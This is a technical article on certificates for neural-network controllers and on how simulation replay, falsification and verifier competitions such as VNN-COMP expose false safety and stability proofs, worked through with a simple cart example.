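# Falsification and simulation replay as checks on certified neural controllers

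## Certificates for neural controllers and how a wrong one gets accepted

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It reads the system's current state, such as its position, speed or angle, and returns a command for the motors. Good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee that a robot will never hit a wall or tip over, so some control researchers try to supply a proof with the controller. The proof takes the form of a certificate, which is a function or set that must satisfy a few conditions. If those conditions are true everywhere they need to be, the system stays safe or settles where it should. Engineers call a controller certified when it comes with a certificate.

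Verifiers sometimes accept a false certificate. Simulation replay and falsification can catch such mistakes by examining runs of the system. In simulation replay, an engineer simulates the controlled system, or takes a log of a real run, and checks the certificate's conditions along the run. In falsification, a program searches over starting states and disturbances for a run that breaks a requirement. A replay or search that finds no violation doesn't prove the certificate is correct, and how much evidence it provides depends on the kind of mistake.

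### The closed loop

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. The plant and controller form a loop, because the state determines the command and the command determines the next state. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write this loop as x' = f(x, π(x)) when time advances in steps, where x is the current state, x' the next state, f the plant's dynamics and π the controller. In continuous time, f(x, π(x)) gives the rate of change of x. A certificate always applies to this closed loop rather than to the network alone, so the old proof no longer applies if the same network is used on a heavier robot.

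Gusts and uneven ground also disturb real machines. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, model the disturbance as an added term w in x' = f(x, u) + w, where u is the command and w can take any value in a bounded set. Because w isn't known in advance, a safety claim has to hold for all of its values.

A cart on a rail is enough to show the parts. Its state x is the distance from a mark, and the plant is x' = x + u + w. The controller is a network with two ReLU units, where relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

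u = −0.1·relu(x) + 0.1·relu(−x)

Only the first unit is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. In both cases u = −0.1x, so the closed loop is x' = 0.9x + w. At each step the controller reduces the cart's distance from 0 by a tenth, and the push w moves it by at most 0.1 in either direction. The cart starts at x = 0.

### Three kinds of certificate

A barrier function proves safety. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, state the conditions for a loop without pushes and with the opposite sign. With the sign turned round, and with the pushes handled as Shakhesi and colleagues handle them, a barrier function B must satisfy:

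- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
- B(x') ≥ λ·B(x) at every state with B(x) ≥ 0 and for every allowed push, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

These conditions suffice because a run starts with B ≥ 0, the third condition keeps B ≥ 0 from each step to the next, and every unsafe state has B < 0. The third, the one-step condition, accounts for most of the difficulty. With λ = 0 it only stops B from falling below zero, while a larger λ also limits how fast B may approach zero. In continuous time, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, require the sum of B and its rate of change to be at least zero wherever B ≥ 0. B can then shrink, but ever more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative.

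A Lyapunov function proves convergence. It is something like an energy that keeps running down. In the stepwise form that Li and colleagues use, V must satisfy:

- V = 0 at the goal state;
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else;
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for some fixed κ > 0.

V then loses at least a fixed fraction of its value at every step, so it tends to zero, and it is zero only at the goal. For the cart without pushes, V(x) = x² works because V(x') = 0.81·V(x). No Lyapunov function can work once there are pushes, because a push can knock the cart off the goal and raise V from zero. The most one can prove then is that the cart stays within some distance of the goal.

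Nearly every Lyapunov certificate comes with two qualifications. The conditions usually hold only on a bounded region, so the proof must also show that runs starting in the region never leave it. And close to the goal, the quantities become too small to check numerically. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, exclude a tiny ball around the goal, on the ground that disturbances of that size are physically insignificant. Li and colleagues do much the same for continuous time, so they prove that runs enter a small set around the goal in finite time. This is probably enough for a drone, but it is weaker than "the system settles at the goal", which is the claim people tend to quote.

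The third kind of certificate is a sequence of computed reachable sets R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, up to some last step. R₀ must contain every starting state. For every state x in Rₜ and every allowed push, the next state x' must lie in Rₜ₊₁. By induction, the true state at step t is then always in Rₜ. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the last step, but the certificate doesn't cover later steps.

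Exact reachable sets cannot practically be computed for nonlinear loops with a neural network inside, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), so programs compute larger sets that enclose them. An overly large set can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false one. For the cart, suppose x lies between −r and r. A crude program bounds u between −0.1r and 0.1r but ignores that u always has the opposite sign to x. It therefore places the next state within 1.1r + 0.1 of the mark, when the correct bound is 0.9r + 0.1. After eight steps its interval extends past 1.14, although the cart can never get beyond 1. Linear bounds of the sort that Li and colleagues propagate through the network preserve the relation between x and u, and can recover the correct bound for this loop.

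Even with good bounds, the overestimate grows when a program encloses the system's possible states one step at a time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this problem excess conservatism. A program can instead bound many steps in one computation. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between tightness and computing time.

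### Learner and verifier

B or V is hard to guess for a complicated plant, so Chang and colleagues split the search between two programs. A learner trains the certificate network, and usually the controller with it, on a finite sample of states, with a penalty wherever a sampled state breaks one of the conditions. A verifier then searches the entire region for a state that breaks one. Their verifier is an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of formulas has a solution. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes a tool built around solvers of the same family. Li and colleagues describe a verifier that computes a guaranteed bound on the condition over a box of states and, if the bound is inconclusive, cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again. Any failing state the verifier finds, called a counterexample, goes into the training sample, and the learner resumes. The cycle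 stops when the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists or, as *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes, at a cut-off such as a time limit.

False certificates occur even though, in theory, these verifiers make only harmless errors. The solver in Chang and colleagues' work can return a spurious counterexample, which leads to some extra training, but if it reports no counterexample, none exists. Shakhesi and colleagues write that their algorithm may reject a valid function but never accepts an invalid one.

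### Property violations and certificate violations

A property violation is a run that breaks the requirement itself, such as one in which the cart hits the wall. A certificate violation is a state, or a state together with a push, at which one of the certificate's conditions is false. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that raises a separate alarm for each kind of violation while the system runs.

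If all the conditions of a barrier function are true, no run from a starting state is unsafe, so an unsafe run means that some condition is false somewhere. But a condition can be false even when every run is safe.

Yu and colleagues point out that no finite run can show a violation of stability, because a system that hasn't settled yet might settle later. A finite run can show a violation of the certificate, though, because two consecutive states are enough to reveal an increase in the Lyapunov function.

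### How a false certificate gets accepted

The simplest way a wrong certificate gets accepted is that nobody checks its conditions exhaustively. Training can bring the penalty to zero and still leave a condition false between the samples. In one example from *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), the first controller and barrier failed formal verification, and a fine-tuned pair passed after one constant in the training loss was raised from 0 to 0.01. Someone who had stopped at zero loss would have had a false certificate and no sign of it. Sometimes the exhaustive check is impossible. Yu and colleagues work on systems that can be run in a simulation engine but whose equations are unavailable, and they say the conditions cannot be guaranteed at every state of such systems.

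A verifier can also work correctly but check a region that doesn't support the claim. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to earlier papers. Those papers verified that V decreases over a box of states, took the largest set of the form "V below some level" that fits in the box, and certified that every run from this set converges. Yang and colleagues object that the set "is not guaranteed to be invariant", meaning that a run may leave it. In discrete time, a state can jump over the edge of the box and land outside, where V is low again but nothing has been verified. A continuous trajectory would have to pass through the edge, where V is too high, so the objection has much less force for papers about continuous time. The objection identifies a gap in the proof, but doesn't show that any run actually escaped.

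The gap is easy to close once noticed. Yang and colleagues also require the next state to lie in the box. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses an outer region large enough to contain every state reachable in one step from the verified region.

A certificate can also be correct when it is issued and stop applying when the environment changes. Lv and colleagues study robots that meet a new obstacle after deployment. The old barrier is still a correct proof for the old unsafe set, but its second condition can fail for the new one because B may be positive where the obstacle now stands. The controller was never trained against the obstacle and may drive the robot into it.

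The last way a wrong certificate gets accepted is the least conspicuous. One of the numbers given to the verifier is wrong, even though the verifier is sound, the region is right, and the world hasn't changed.

### A wrong number

Take the cart again, with the claimed barrier

B(x) = 0.9 − |x|

which amounts to the claim that the cart never gets farther than 0.9 from the mark. Let "unsafe" mean |x| above 0.9 for the moment. The first two conditions are fine: B(0) = 0.9, and B is negative at every unsafe state. The one-step condition, in its weakest form with λ = 0, requires that from any x with |x| ≤ 0.9 and under any allowed push the next state again has |x'| ≤ 0.9. The worst case starts at the edge with the largest push outward, and it lands at 0.9 × 0.9 plus the bound on the push.

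The true bound on w is 0.1, but suppose that whoever set up the verifier entered 0.09. The worst case is then 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, which just satisfies the condition, so the verifier reports a proof. With the true bound, the sum is 0.91. At x = 0.9 and w = 0.1, the next state has B = −0.01, so the certificate is false.

The verifier worked correctly here. Shakhesi and colleagues' algorithm takes the disturbance set as an input, along with the plant's equations and the candidate function, and its guarantee is only as reliable as those inputs. Their sufficient condition requires the one-step condition to hold without any disturbance, by a margin of at least L times the largest disturbance, where L limits how steeply B can change. For the cart, L is 1 and the margin at the edge is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, so the check passes exactly when the disturbance bound is at most 0.09.

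Is the cart actually unsafe? That depends on where the wall is.

Put it at 0.9. If the push is +0.1 at every step, the cart moves to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and in general to 1 − 0.9ᵗ after t steps. After 22 steps it stands at about 0.9015. So the system is unsafe, and the accepted proof said otherwise. (Pushes drawn independently at random almost never line up like that.)

If the wall is at 1 instead and nothing else changes, then from any |x| ≤ 1 the next state satisfies |x'| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, whatever the push. No run gets past the wall, and 1 − |x| is a valid barrier that proves the cart is safe. The claimed barrier 0.9 − |x| still meets the first two conditions and fails the third, at the same state and under the same push as before, even though no run breaks the safety requirement.

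This second case matters because someone may later rely on the certified bound of 0.9 on the cart's position and put a shelf at 0.95. Under the steady push, the cart reaches 0.95 in 29 steps.

The size of this error follows from a theorem in Li and colleagues' tutorial for loops with bounded pushes. If V shrinks by a fraction κ at each step, apart from what the push adds, and the push adds at most ν, then a run that starts with V at or below ν/κ stays there. With V(x) = |x|, the cart has κ = 0.1. The true bound gives a level of 0.1/0.1 = 1 and the mistaken one gives 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, so an error of 0.01 in the bound on the push moves the claimed edge by 0.1. The same error makes a computed reachable set too small at every step after the start, because the interval after t steps comes out as ±0.9·(1 − 0.9ᵗ) instead of ±(1 − 0.9ᵗ).

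The verifier returns "verified" for both versions of the cart, and rerunning it with the same inputs will give the same result. An engineer who doubts that result could instead simulate the loop with pushes up to the real limit of 0.1 and monitor B. Which mistakes of this kind would she find?

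## The view that only an exhaustive check counts

On the strictest view of certification, the engineer's simulations can show that a certificate is false but cannot prove it true. If B drops below zero in one of them, she can discard the certificate. Otherwise she still has no proof, because a certificate is a claim about every state and every allowed push, and she has tested only finitely many of each.

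### Every state means every state

Random sampling can easily miss a violation. The cart's one-step condition covers pairs of a position x between −0.9 and 0.9 and a push w between −0.1 and 0.1. With the claimed barrier 0.9 − |x|, the condition fails only in two small corners of that rectangle, which make up 1/3,240 of its area. There the cart is near the edge and the push is outward and close to its limit. An engineer who draws 1,000 pairs at random has about a 73% chance of seeing no violation, even though this problem has only two variables.

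Training makes sampling less likely to find a violation, because the learner adjusts the network until the conditions hold at the sampled states. The errors that remain are the ones this kind of sampling tends to miss. Chang and colleagues therefore hold that a violation "can not just be estimated" and that the conditions need a guarantee over all states.

Simulation also leaves a gap in time, since a barrier function covers runs of any length and every simulation ends. Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, give this as the reason for looking for a barrier function.

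Tests on a grid of points can prove that a condition holds everywhere if the grid is fine enough and someone also bounds how much the condition can change between one point and the next. Without that bound, the tests don't rule out a violation between points. With 100 points per axis, the grid has 10,000 points for the cart and a trillion for a system with six state variables.

That leaves execution with a modest job. One bad run disposes of a candidate in seconds, before anyone spends hours on the exhaustive check.

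### A falsifier that runs nothing

The vocabulary here can mislead. Chang and colleagues call their verifier a "falsifier", but it never simulates a run. It searches for certificate violations. Their simplest example is a pendulum balanced upside down, with two state variables (angle and angular speed). The loop goes like this:

1. The program draws 500 random states. It starts V as a random network, and it starts the controller from a standard linear design that works near the upright position.
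2. The learner computes a penalty from the sampled states, which grows with how far V falls below zero and how fast V rises, and adds the square of V at the goal. It then adjusts V and the controller together to shrink the penalty.
3. The program writes down the opposite of the claim as a formula: there is a state, outside a small ball around the goal, at which V is zero or negative or its rate of change is zero or positive.
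4. A solver called dReal looks for a state that makes the formula true. If there is none, the certificate stands. Otherwise the program goes back to step 2 with that state added to the sample.

For the pendulum, the solver took 0.6 units of time and learning took 25.5. The solver took about 760 times as long as this on a balancing robot with two links and four state variables, but only about 85 times as long on a ducted fan with six state variables. Solving time therefore depends on the form of the plant's equations as well as their number.

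Leaving out the ball in step 3 can weaken the check more than it seems to. For the two-link robot, the certificate covers states within 0.5 of the upright position, and by the paper's formula the final check leaves out those within 0.1. If one link's angle accounts for all 0.1, that link is leaning by nearly six degrees. Chang and colleagues' phrase "physically insignificant" seems generous for a lean of that size.

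Retraining on a new counterexample can damage the network somewhere else, and Chen and colleagues point out that training and verification may alternate forever. To address this, they tune only the last layer of the network. B is linear in that layer's weights, so each counterexample rules out all the weight settings on one side of a plane. If any setting of the last layer gives a valid barrier, their procedure finds one after finitely many rounds. If none does, the guarantee does not apply and the earlier layers need retraining.

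### What the solver's tolerance does to an answer

No general procedure can decide exactly whether formulas with sines and exponentials have solutions, so dReal works with a tolerance δ and gives one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution. "δ-satisfiable" means that the formula has a solution if each inequality is allowed to fail by up to δ. Chang and colleagues set δ to 0.01.

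If the cart's wall is at 1 again, B(x) = 1 − |x| is a valid barrier. A violation would be a position x and a push w that make 1 − |0.9x + w| negative. None exists, but at x = 1 and w = 0.1 the expression is exactly 0, and with δ = 0.01 any value below 0.01 satisfies the loosened formula. So dReal may return x = 1 and w = 0.1 as a counterexample to a valid certificate. The engineer can rule it out by substituting the point into the original condition, which gives B = 0, an allowed value.

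The false certificate 0.9 − |x| has a real violation at x = 0.9 and w = 0.1, but dReal might instead return x = 0.9 and w = 0.085, where B is 0.005 and there is no violation. So a reported counterexample does not show that a finished certificate is wrong until someone has evaluated the condition at that point and found that it fails.

The tolerance can also keep a valid certificate from passing if it has no margin. The barrier 1 − |x| may never pass, however often the engineer reruns the solver, so learners have to aim for conditions that hold with a margin. For the ducted fan and the two-link robot, Chang and colleagues instead relaxed the conditions slightly after training had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The solver's "unsatisfiable" result then applies to the relaxed conditions, and proving the original ones takes a separate argument.

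### Bounds in place of solvers

Edwards and colleagues kept the same loop in Fossil 2.0 and let the user choose the solver. In their introductory example, the user enters two equations, one with a cubic term, and asks for a Lyapunov function on a disc of radius 1. The learner trains a five-unit network on 1,000 samples, and the solver Z3 attempts the proof. The tolerance problem disappears in this example because everything is polynomial, and Z3 can decide polynomial formulas exactly. Edwards and colleagues make soundness central to their case for the tool, and they mark SOStools, an older package that searches for polynomial certificates, as unsound.

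Solvers slow down badly as the network grows. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) avoid them in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. Their certificates are control barrier functions, which require only that at each state some allowed command satisfies the one-step condition. The program divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). Over each simplex, it computes one linear function that lies below the condition and another that lies above it. If the lower function is never negative, the condition holds throughout the simplex. If the upper function is negative at some state in the claimed safe set, the condition fails there and the certificate is invalid. Otherwise, the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and checks the pieces.

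A counterexample from this method is genuine, because if the upper bound is negative, the true value must be negative too. The method is also much faster than dReal. On two networks with two layers of 64 units, dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, while the method of Vertovec and colleagues took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. On two further benchmarks, one with a 512-unit network, dReal timed out, while the bounds method reached an answer in 25 and 145 seconds.

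### An exact test for ReLU barrier functions

Chang and colleagues excluded ReLU networks as Lyapunov functions because the rate of change of V has no ordinary definition at their kinks. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) found a test for barrier functions that handles the kinks exactly.

A ReLU unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function B(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, not the push. The states that produce the pattern form a region with flat sides. The edge of the claimed safe set, where B = 0, is therefore made of flat pieces.

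In continuous time, a run can't leave the safe set without crossing this surface, so the test only has to look there. The vector w points towards larger B, which is into the safe set, and f(x) is the system's velocity. If w·f(x) ≥ 0, the velocity points inward or along the surface. Ren and colleagues prove that no run ever leaves the set if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every point of every flat piece. (The proof assumes that f is reasonably smooth and that B is zero only on the edge of the set.)

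The "only if" half makes disproof possible, because one point with w·f(x) < 0 then proves that some run starts in the claimed safe set and leaves it. Zhang and colleagues published an "if and only if" condition in 2023, but their method based on it could only verify certificates, not disprove them. It needed separate checks where flat pieces meet, and m regions meeting at a point give 2ᵐ − 1 combinations. They also had to tighten the condition slightly before an optimiser could handle it, so a failed test might be due to the tightening. Ren and colleagues show that these separate checks are unnecessary, because if the condition holds on each flat piece, including its boundary, no run can leave the set where pieces meet.

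Their program starts from one state where B is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until its ends are close together on opposite sides of the surface. This locates a first region. The program then checks each side of the region, moves into the neighbouring region across each side the surface passes through, and stops when it finds no new regions. If the surface is in one piece, this finds every region the surface passes through.

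Inside each region, an optimiser looks for the smallest value of w·f(x) on the flat piece, and any negative value disproves the certificate. For a linear plant the optimiser finds the true minimum, so finding no negative value proves the certificate. For a nonlinear plant it may miss the minimum, so dReal has to confirm that no negative value exists. This avoids most of the problems with δ, because disproofs come from points at which anyone can evaluate w·f(x), and proofs come from the answer "unsatisfiable". A δ-satisfiable answer would still leave a certificate undecided, but that didn't happen in the experiments.

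Ren and colleagues tried the test on 24 barrier functions for four systems. They give the running times without a unit, but seconds is the only plausible one.

| System | State variables | Proved true | Proved false | Running time (shortest to longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 to 774 |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 to 19,686 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 to 22,571 |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 348 to 31,113 |

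Zhang and colleagues' method approved five of the 24, all for the two-variable system, and returned "unknown" or crashed on the rest. None of the four systems has a neural controller or any pushes, so the experiments test the certificates but provide little evidence about harder closed loops.

An existing training method produced the seven false certificates, and nobody planted the errors. The two for Decay best support the strict view. Decay's runs start within 0.2 of the origin and stay there because its equations constantly shrink every coordinate. The unsafe ball is centred where every coordinate equals 3, so the system is safe, yet these two of its four certificates each describe a set that some run leaves. Replaying either certificate on runs from the permitted starting states would show nothing wrong, unless the bad part of the surface happened to cut through the small starting ball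 around the origin. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether Decay is safe, but someone who trusts the claimed set and starts the system elsewhere inside it may see it leave.

### The cost of more dimensions

The same experiments show why people give up on exhaustive checks. With one layer of 32 units, the surface passes through 48 regions in two dimensions, 168 in three and 1,204 in four, according to the appendix of Ren and colleagues' paper. In six dimensions, a layer of only 20 units gives 7,087 regions, and the test took five and a half hours. The slowest test took more than eight and a half hours, for a network with 24 units in all.

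Listing the regions took nearly all of that time. The certificate that took longest to check was false, and the optimiser took 13 seconds to show this once the list was complete. A program that tested each region as soon as it was found might have stopped far sooner. This would help only with false certificates, because proving a certificate true requires the whole list.

Bound propagation has a form of the same problem. Vertovec and colleagues' slowest benchmark took 36 minutes and more than three million regions. A verifier that has to halve every side of a box gets four boxes in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve, the usual number of state variables for a drone. Simulating the same drone takes only a little longer with each added variable. An engineer with a large system may be unable to get a finished proof, and running simulations is then the only practical way to check the system.

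### The verifier is software too

An exhaustive check is done by a program, which can have bugs, on equations that may not match the real system. Researchers have caught verifiers accepting false claims. A proof about real numbers may also fail to hold on hardware that rounds. Ren and colleagues, who share the view that only exhaustive checks count, object that Zhang and colleagues' approvals are reliable only if a numerical optimiser found the true optimum every time, which it often doesn't in nonlinear problems.

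Defenders of the strict view answer the worry about software by making the verifier stricter. Vertovec and colleagues bound the error from replacing the plant's equations with linear ones and include it in the proof. Ren and colleagues use dReal to check the cases where the optimiser might be wrong. Defenders can add that repairing a verifier benefits every later certificate, while testing has to start again each time. This is a fair answer for errors that someone has thought of, but it does less to address ordinary bugs.

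People who hold this view answer the worry about the model by saying that a simulator has a model too. They are right, and a simulator can repeat the verifier's mistake. If the engineer's simulator draws the cart's pushes from the same mistaken range, up to 0.09, the simulated cart never gets past 0.9 and every run agrees with the false certificate. But if she simulates with the real limit, or reads a log from the actual cart, she gets information that the verification didn't use.

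## The view that a claimed proof should be replayed in simulation

An engineer who simulates the cart with pushes up to 0.1 can refute a false certificate without finding out why the verifier approved it. One state and one push at which a condition fails are enough, whether the mistake came from a bug, a mistyped bound or a faulty solver. People who hold this view agree that passing a replay doesn't prove a certificate correct, but they want a replay after every claimed proof because a failure shows that the certificate is false.

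A refutation also requires much less trust than a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the developers' description of alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier in Li and colleagues' tutorial. The verifier computes bounds, splits the problem into cases, adds constraints to tighten the bounds, and for smaller networks passes the problem to an optimiser. Anyone who accepts its proofs has to trust all of that code. To accept a refutation, the engineer only has to trust a program that evaluates the controller, advances the plant by one step, evaluates the certificate before and after, and compares the two values. For the cart this takes a few lines, which she can check by hand. She doesn't have to trust the program that found the bad state, because she recomputes everything from the state and the push.

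### Replaying a barrier function

A run consists of a starting state x₀, a push at each step (w₀, w₁ and so on) and the states that follow. Before replaying it, the engineer should check that every push is within the real limit, since a failure on a run that breaks the proof's assumptions doesn't refute the proof. Logs of real machines don't usually record pushes. But if the push is added to the next state, as in the cart's equation, she can recover it by subtracting the next state that the plant's equations predict without a push from the recorded one. If a recovered push is above the limit used in the proof, either the limit is too low for this machine, or the equations or measurements are wrong. The proof may still be correct under its assumptions, but she can't rely on it for this machine.

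For a barrier function B with constant λ, the replay goes like this:

1. Compute B(x₀). If x₀ is a permitted starting state and B(x₀) < 0, the condition on starting states is false.
2. Check whether each state of the run is unsafe. If an unsafe state has B ≥ 0, the condition on unsafe states is false.
3. At each state with B(xₜ) ≥ 0, compute B(xₜ₊₁). If it is below λ·B(xₜ), the one-step condition is false at the state xₜ and the push wₜ.

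Any of these failures refutes the certificate, but only a run that starts in a permitted state and reaches an unsafe one disproves the safety claim.

Replaying such an unsafe run always finds a state where a barrier condition fails, because the argument that a barrier function keeps a run safe uses the conditions only at the states of that run. So an engineer who has an unsafe run doesn't have to search the rest of the state space for the false condition.

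A replay can catch errors sooner if it checks the one-step condition with the λ that the certificate claims, as well as whether B goes negative. With the mistaken push limit of 0.09, the cart's false barrier 0.9 − |x| passes the verifier with λ = 0 and also with λ = 0.9, because the worst push within that limit leaves B at nine tenths of its previous value. If the engineer checks only the sign of B, she detects the error after 22 steps of a steady 0.1 push, and almost never with random pushes. If she checks the condition with λ = 0.9, a single push of 0.1 from the mark exposes the error, because B falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the condition requires at least 0.81. When she draws pushes evenly from the true range, about one in twenty is an outward push beyond 0.09, so a run of 100 steps has a better than 99% chance of exposing the error.

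This works because the larger λ leaves the certificate no slack at any state, so an error in the push limit shows up at every state. A trained certificate may have plenty of slack at most states but be false in one small patch, and then the replay finds nothing until a run enters that patch.

### Replaying a Lyapunov function

For a Lyapunov function V with rate κ, a claimed region and a small excluded ball around the goal, the replay is:

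1. Check that x₀ lies in the claimed region.
2. At each state outside the ball, check that V(xₜ) > 0 and that V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(xₜ).
3. Check that xₜ₊₁ still lies in the region.
4. Stop when the run enters the ball.

If V is zero or negative at a state, or shrinks too slowly from it, a condition of the certificate is false there, but the system may still settle. Suppose someone claims V(x) = x² with κ = 0.2 for the cart without pushes. From x = 0.5, the first step reduces V from 0.25 to 0.2025, but the claimed rate requires 0.2 or less. This refutes the claimed rate, although the cart does settle at the mark.

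Checking that the run stays in the region is useful even if V keeps falling, because every check on V can pass at a step that jumps out of the verified box. Yang and colleagues found this gap in earlier papers. An exit proves that the region doesn't contain every run that starts in it, so the convergence proof doesn't cover this run, though it may still come back and settle.

For a continuous-time certificate, the engineer can compute the rate of change of the Lyapunov function V or the barrier function B at any state directly from the plant's equations. The certificate's condition has to hold at that state however the system reached it, so an inaccurate simulation can still lead to a correct refutation.

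### Replaying reachable sets

With reachable sets R₀, R₁ and so on, the check is membership:

1. Check that x₀ lies in R₀.
2. At every time stamp t up to the last step, check that xₜ lies in Rₜ.

The first failure proves that Rₜ doesn't contain every state the loop can be in at time t. If the program builds each set from the one before, the mistake must be in the step from Rₜ₋₁ to Rₜ, since xₜ₋₁ was still inside Rₜ₋₁. The system may still be safe, because a state outside Rₜ can be far from any dangerous state.

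The cart's mistaken push limit, which is very hard to find from the sign of B, is very easy to find from a reachable set. The claimed R₁ runs from −0.09 to 0.09, so any first push beyond 0.09 in either direction refutes it. One random run in ten starts with such a push, so 50 runs have a 99.5% chance of including at least one.

Two practical matters can spoil the check. The run and the sets have to share a clock: under a steady push of 0.1 the cart is at 0.19 after two steps, and if the log is one step ahead, the engineer will compare this with the correct R₁, which ends at 0.1, and report an error that isn't there. And the run has to be accurate all the way from x₀, since the claim concerns only states that the loop can really reach. (Membership is trivial to test for a box. Some programs use shapes with slanted sides, for which the test may need a small optimisation, and the engineer then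 has to trust a little more code.)

### How a competition settles disagreements

Developers of neural network verifiers have for years used concrete counterexamples to check the tools' claims. Since 2020 they have entered their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. A tool can answer that the condition holds for every allowed input, answer that it is violated, or give no answer.

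The VNN-COMP organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must prove it by supplying an input. The organisers run the network on that input themselves, ignore the output the tool recorded, and accept the violation if and only if the counterexample is valid. One valid input therefore overrules any number of tools that answered "holds".

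A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. The 2026 rules use the same scoring. In that year's benchmark of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, the tool NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones. Its total was −3,270 points, which counted as zero.

In the 2026 main track, which had 3,373 problems, the organisers counted 1,135 wrong answers in total from the thirteen tools. Agate gave 955 of them, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, and five others 28 between them. The remaining five gave none. Ladner and colleagues label the count "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", so it includes violations reported without a valid counterexample as well as false proofs. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples, and Agate wasn't credited with any violations in the track, so bad counterexamples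 probably explain most of its 955. The count is evidence that verifiers give wrong answers, but it doesn't measure how often they approve something false.

Vibecheck, which came second and gave no wrong answers, shows why people want this kind of check. Its developers call it "vibe-coded" because an AI system wrote the program over two months, using Claude Code and mostly the model Opus 4.8. Someone who distrusts code written this way can check a violation the tool reports without reading the code. They can't check its "holds" answers in the same way, and a longer-term goal of the organisers is to require tools to supply checkable proofs for those too.

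### Counterexamples on the boundary

Until 2025, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the requirements by a small fixed tolerance, because verifiers and the reference software round differently. Ladner and colleagues point out that loosening the requirements can turn a problem without counterexamples into one that has them. One tool could prove the original condition, another could return an input that violated only the loosened version, and the rules could count both as correct. dReal's tolerance causes the same problem for the cart's valid barrier 1 − |x|.

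From 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network in one fixed software environment and compare the outputs with the original requirements. If an output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its 10 points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that answered "holds".

The same rule would work for an engineer who replays a certificate. A value of B far below what the condition allows refutes the certificate. If B is too low by only 0.00001, she should recompute it more precisely before rejecting the certificate, because rounding can differ between machines.

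### When nobody finds a counterexample

The competition's rule can't catch a false proof if every tool misses the counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that this happened in 2023. One benchmark tested whether small vision transformers, a type of image classifier, keep their answer when someone alters the pixels slightly. The verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem, and no participant found a violation in any of them. Marabou's proofs were later found to be unsound because of trouble with an external solver.

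The 2026 competition included the same benchmark, with 200 problems. A tool called ACT reported a proof for all 200, while the next best, alpha-beta-CROWN, managed 123. Again no tool found a violation. ACT's result may be correct, but it is surprising because ACT proved only 35 conditions in another image benchmark, where alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. The lack of counterexamples doesn't settle the matter, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find one before the competition. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

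ACT has a built-in replay much like the one for reachable sets. It runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the values lie inside the bounds ACT has computed. This can expose wrong bounds, but like any replay it can't show that the bounds are right.

### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built networks that they knew to be wrong at chosen inputs, because the correct answers were otherwise missing. Each problem in their benchmark consists of a point, a box around it and the claim that the network labels every input in the box correctly. If a verifier reports a proof of this claim for a box that contains a planted counterexample, the verifier has a bug.

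The difficulty is that verifiers look for easy counterexamples before they attempt a proof. Many use a gradient attack, which starts from a random input in the box and moves it step by step in the direction that most weakens the network's answer. A planted counterexample only tests the proof itself if this first search misses it. Zhou and colleagues therefore went through these steps for each of 26 small networks:

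1. They drew 20 random points, and for ten of them picked a counterexample close to a corner of the box.
2. They trained the network to get the ten planted inputs wrong, but only just. Without a cap on how wrong it was, hardly any of the counterexamples stayed hidden.
3. At the same time they trained it to answer correctly on every input that gradient attacks had found in the last 300 rounds of training. When they used only the latest round, none stayed hidden.
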